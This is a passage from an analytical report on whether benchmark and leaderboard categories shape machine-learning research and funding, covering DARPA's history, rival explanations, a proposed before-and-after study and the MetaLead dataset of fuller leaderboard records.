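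Critics have long argued that benchmarks narrow the choice of problems or methods. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) blamed the UCI archive, a widely used collection of datasets, for drawing too much effort into classification and regression and away from other machine-learning problems. Its argument is an early version of the claim that task divisions steer research, but the archive may also have reflected what researchers already wanted to study.

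Bernard Koch and David Peterson make a more developed argument in their historical research. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they attribute the decline of methods such as support vector machines and Bayesian networks after about 2014 partly to benchmarks that suited deep learning better. They argue that if publication depends on leading scores, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Singh and colleagues cite the same research when they describe benchmarks as central to research priorities, so their paper and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* are not independent evidence for the claim.

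All of these studies concern whole benchmarks or fields. None compares a method's citations before and after an organiser moved it to another category.

### Funding

The clearest evidence that evaluation can affect funding comes from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that DARPA's early grants required no specific results. One credited Anthony Tether, who became director in 2001, with making annual performance measurements a condition of funding. Others credited different officials, and a published tribute dates the change in priorities to the mid-1980s, so the timing is uncertain.

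Some interviewees thought this deprived the field of promising ideas, because agencies did not fund methods that performed poorly at first. They gave neural networks, which remained out of favour until 2011, as an example. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives a more favourable example, crediting DARPA's authority and money with making shared benchmarks the norm and encouraging the shift from symbolic AI, based on explicit rules, to machine learning.

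In this history the funder chose the test, and the test then influenced which methods received money. A leaderboard category would work differently, because an outside organiser would create it and a funder would then respond to it. None of the eight cases includes a call for proposals, a prize or a grant that cites a leaderboard category as the reason to support an alignment method. The large investments in Arena funded the company that runs the leaderboard, not any method that ranks well on it.

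Funding programmes for AI safety could provide better evidence. The SafeBench competition and the benchmark grants from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, support the creation of tests, so in these cases funders mainly influence benchmarks rather than the reverse. The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research itself, so a leaderboard category could more plausibly affect which methods it funds.

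It is unclear whether a leaderboard influenced the topics of any of these programmes. A shared heading such as "robustness" would not show that one did, because researchers used such terms long before the current leaderboards. Staff may consult a leaderboard without mentioning it in public, so the answer might be in drafts and reviewers' comments.

### Other explanations for the same patterns

Categories may follow methods that are already popular. People interviewed by Gururaja and colleagues described a recurring cycle in which an influential paper appears and many researchers then apply its method to new tasks. This gives organisers good reason to add a category for the method. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) finds that almost all of the ten leading themes in recent benchmark papers concern current work on large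 language models, which fits this explanation.

The dates in the eight cases also fit the explanation that leaderboard categories follow research trends. DPO was already popular when RewardBench gave it a type and when the Open LLM Leaderboard first named it in a label. If the number of DPO papers rose after either date, that would mostly show that organisers had noticed a trend.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) reports that attention across AI research became sharply more unequal after 2017, years before any of these leaderboards existed. A study that began in 2023 could also easily mistake the later part of this trend for a leaderboard effect.

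Causation can also run in both directions. *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, which covers AI research from 1956 to 2021, concludes that benchmarks and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, at which large neural networks excelled. Because these networks were hard to understand by other means, researchers came to depend more on benchmarks. Something similar could have happened with LLM judges, since organisers also had more reason to display chat models that became better judges.

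Access to models is another explanation, since researchers can't retrain a commercial model they use through a paid service. Both access and labels affected reWordBench, where most generative candidates were not public and selection by type excluded every custom classifier. That study is unusually informative because the two explanations apply to different models.

Software can have a similar effect. Gururaja and colleagues describe a "software lottery", in which researchers choose methods partly because common tools make them easy to run. If a popular library adds a method in the same month that a leaderboard adds a category, either change could explain a later rise in comparisons.

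### A before-and-after study

Suppose a leaderboard hides type A by default, leaves all scores unchanged and keeps a similar type B visible. Researchers could count how many new papers test against each type before and after the change, then calculate

$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}).$$

If comparisons with A fall from 30% to 24% of papers while those with B rise from 40% to 44%, the estimated effect is −6 − 4 = −10 percentage points. Subtracting the change in B removes anything that affected both types equally, such as general growth in the field.

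To test whether popularity explains the result, the researchers would also need figures for several earlier periods. If A had already been declining relative to B at the same rate, hiding A probably made little difference. To separate the effect of access, they could count only models with downloadable weights and exclude papers written soon after a major software release. They could also check papers already in progress when the display changed, which should show little effect.

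RewardBench's hidden generative box stayed unticked too briefly to be a good test of its effects. AlpacaEval's new default lasted much longer, but it also gave researchers new information about length bias. A researcher who dropped a verbose model might have responded to that information rather than to the order of the table.

The Open LLM Leaderboard's decision to hide merges looks more suitable, since it lasted for more than a year and did not alter the models' scores. Researchers could compare the number of new DPO models built on merges with the number built on ordinary fine-tuned models. They would have to identify merges from the models' ancestry, because uploaders changed their tags after the rule came in. But people began to suspect that merges were contaminated at about the same time, and that suspicion alone could have discouraged them from building on merges.

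Small effects would be hard to detect in published papers. At the usual 5% significance level, a study would need about 850 papers from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop from 30% to 24%, and even more to compare that drop with the change in B. A specialised topic such as reward modelling may not produce enough papers in a few months.

An experiment on visitors would be easier. The organisers could randomly assign visitors to different default views and record which models they open or download. The Open LLM Leaderboard had more than enough visitors for this. The experiment would measure attention directly and rule out most other explanations, but it couldn't show whether that attention later changed anyone's research.

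### Leaderboards that record every result

Some researchers have tried to reduce the influence of a single ranking by recording more information from each paper. *A Position Paper on the Automatic Generation of Machine Learning Leaderboards* (Timmer, Wan and Hou, 2025) found that most systems for building leaderboards from papers keep only the best scores, so if a paper presents two methods, usually only the stronger one appears. It recommended including all results, with more detail about how researchers obtained them.

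*METALEAD* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) puts part of this into practice. Its dataset contains 3,568 results from 43 machine-learning papers, where an earlier dataset had kept 295. The new dataset labels each result by its role in the paper and lists training data separately from test data.

| Role in the paper | Results |
|---|---|
| Baseline, meaning an existing method used for comparison | 1,919 |
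| Proposed method | 809 |
| Variation of the proposed method | 840 |

More than half of the results are baselines. In one example, a conventional leaderboard shows two papers' best scores, 91.62 and 90.32, while the fuller record also includes a baseline at 90.20. A company might prefer that baseline if it is cheaper to run.

Unlike RewardBench's types, these labels can change from paper to paper. DPO was the proposed method in its original paper and a baseline in the SimPO paper. Readers can also use the label to see who had a reason to make the method look good. Baseline scores can vary a lot between papers, as DPO's did between the SimPO paper and the later GANPO comparison. A reader who saw both results marked as baselines would know to ask how carefully each team had tuned DPO.

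People can apply the labels consistently. Two annotators labelled a first batch of five papers with a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After revising their instructions, they reached 0.94 on a second batch. Some papers were still ambiguous, including one that called a method a baseline in the text and "Ours" in a table. One annotator labelled the remaining papers alone.

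Automation was much less reliable. When given a list of possible tasks, datasets and metrics, the best model reconstructed 49% of MetaLead's leaderboards. Without the list, the best result was 25%. Newer models may do better, but a public leaderboard with thousands of papers would still need people to check the entries.

MetaLead also doesn't record method names, which a study of alignment methods would need. A visitor could filter for baselines but not for DPO. Timmer and colleagues hope to add names later, but note that annotators in earlier research often disagreed about how to label machine-learning models. With names, the dataset would show which methods researchers had tested against, so it could supply the counts for a before-and-after study.

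No one has yet tested whether the fuller record changes what researchers compare. The record removes the selection of best scores within each paper, but it can't restore experiments that nobody ran or published. Someone still has to choose which of the 3,568 results a visitor sees first. Timmer and colleagues suggest letting visitors define their own view, which helps only those who know what to change. In *The Trust Paradox*, one of the systems and privacy researchers didn't know what the benchmark columns meant.

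Dividing the results more finely has a drawback too, because more methods can come first by chance. Five of the eight participants in that study wanted separate scores for different tasks, which would help someone who needs a model for one purpose. But if ten methods are equally good and chance alone decides the winner in each of six independent sections, an average of between four and five methods will lead at least one section. Showing margins of error beside the ranks, as some participants asked, would make these accidental wins easier to recognise.
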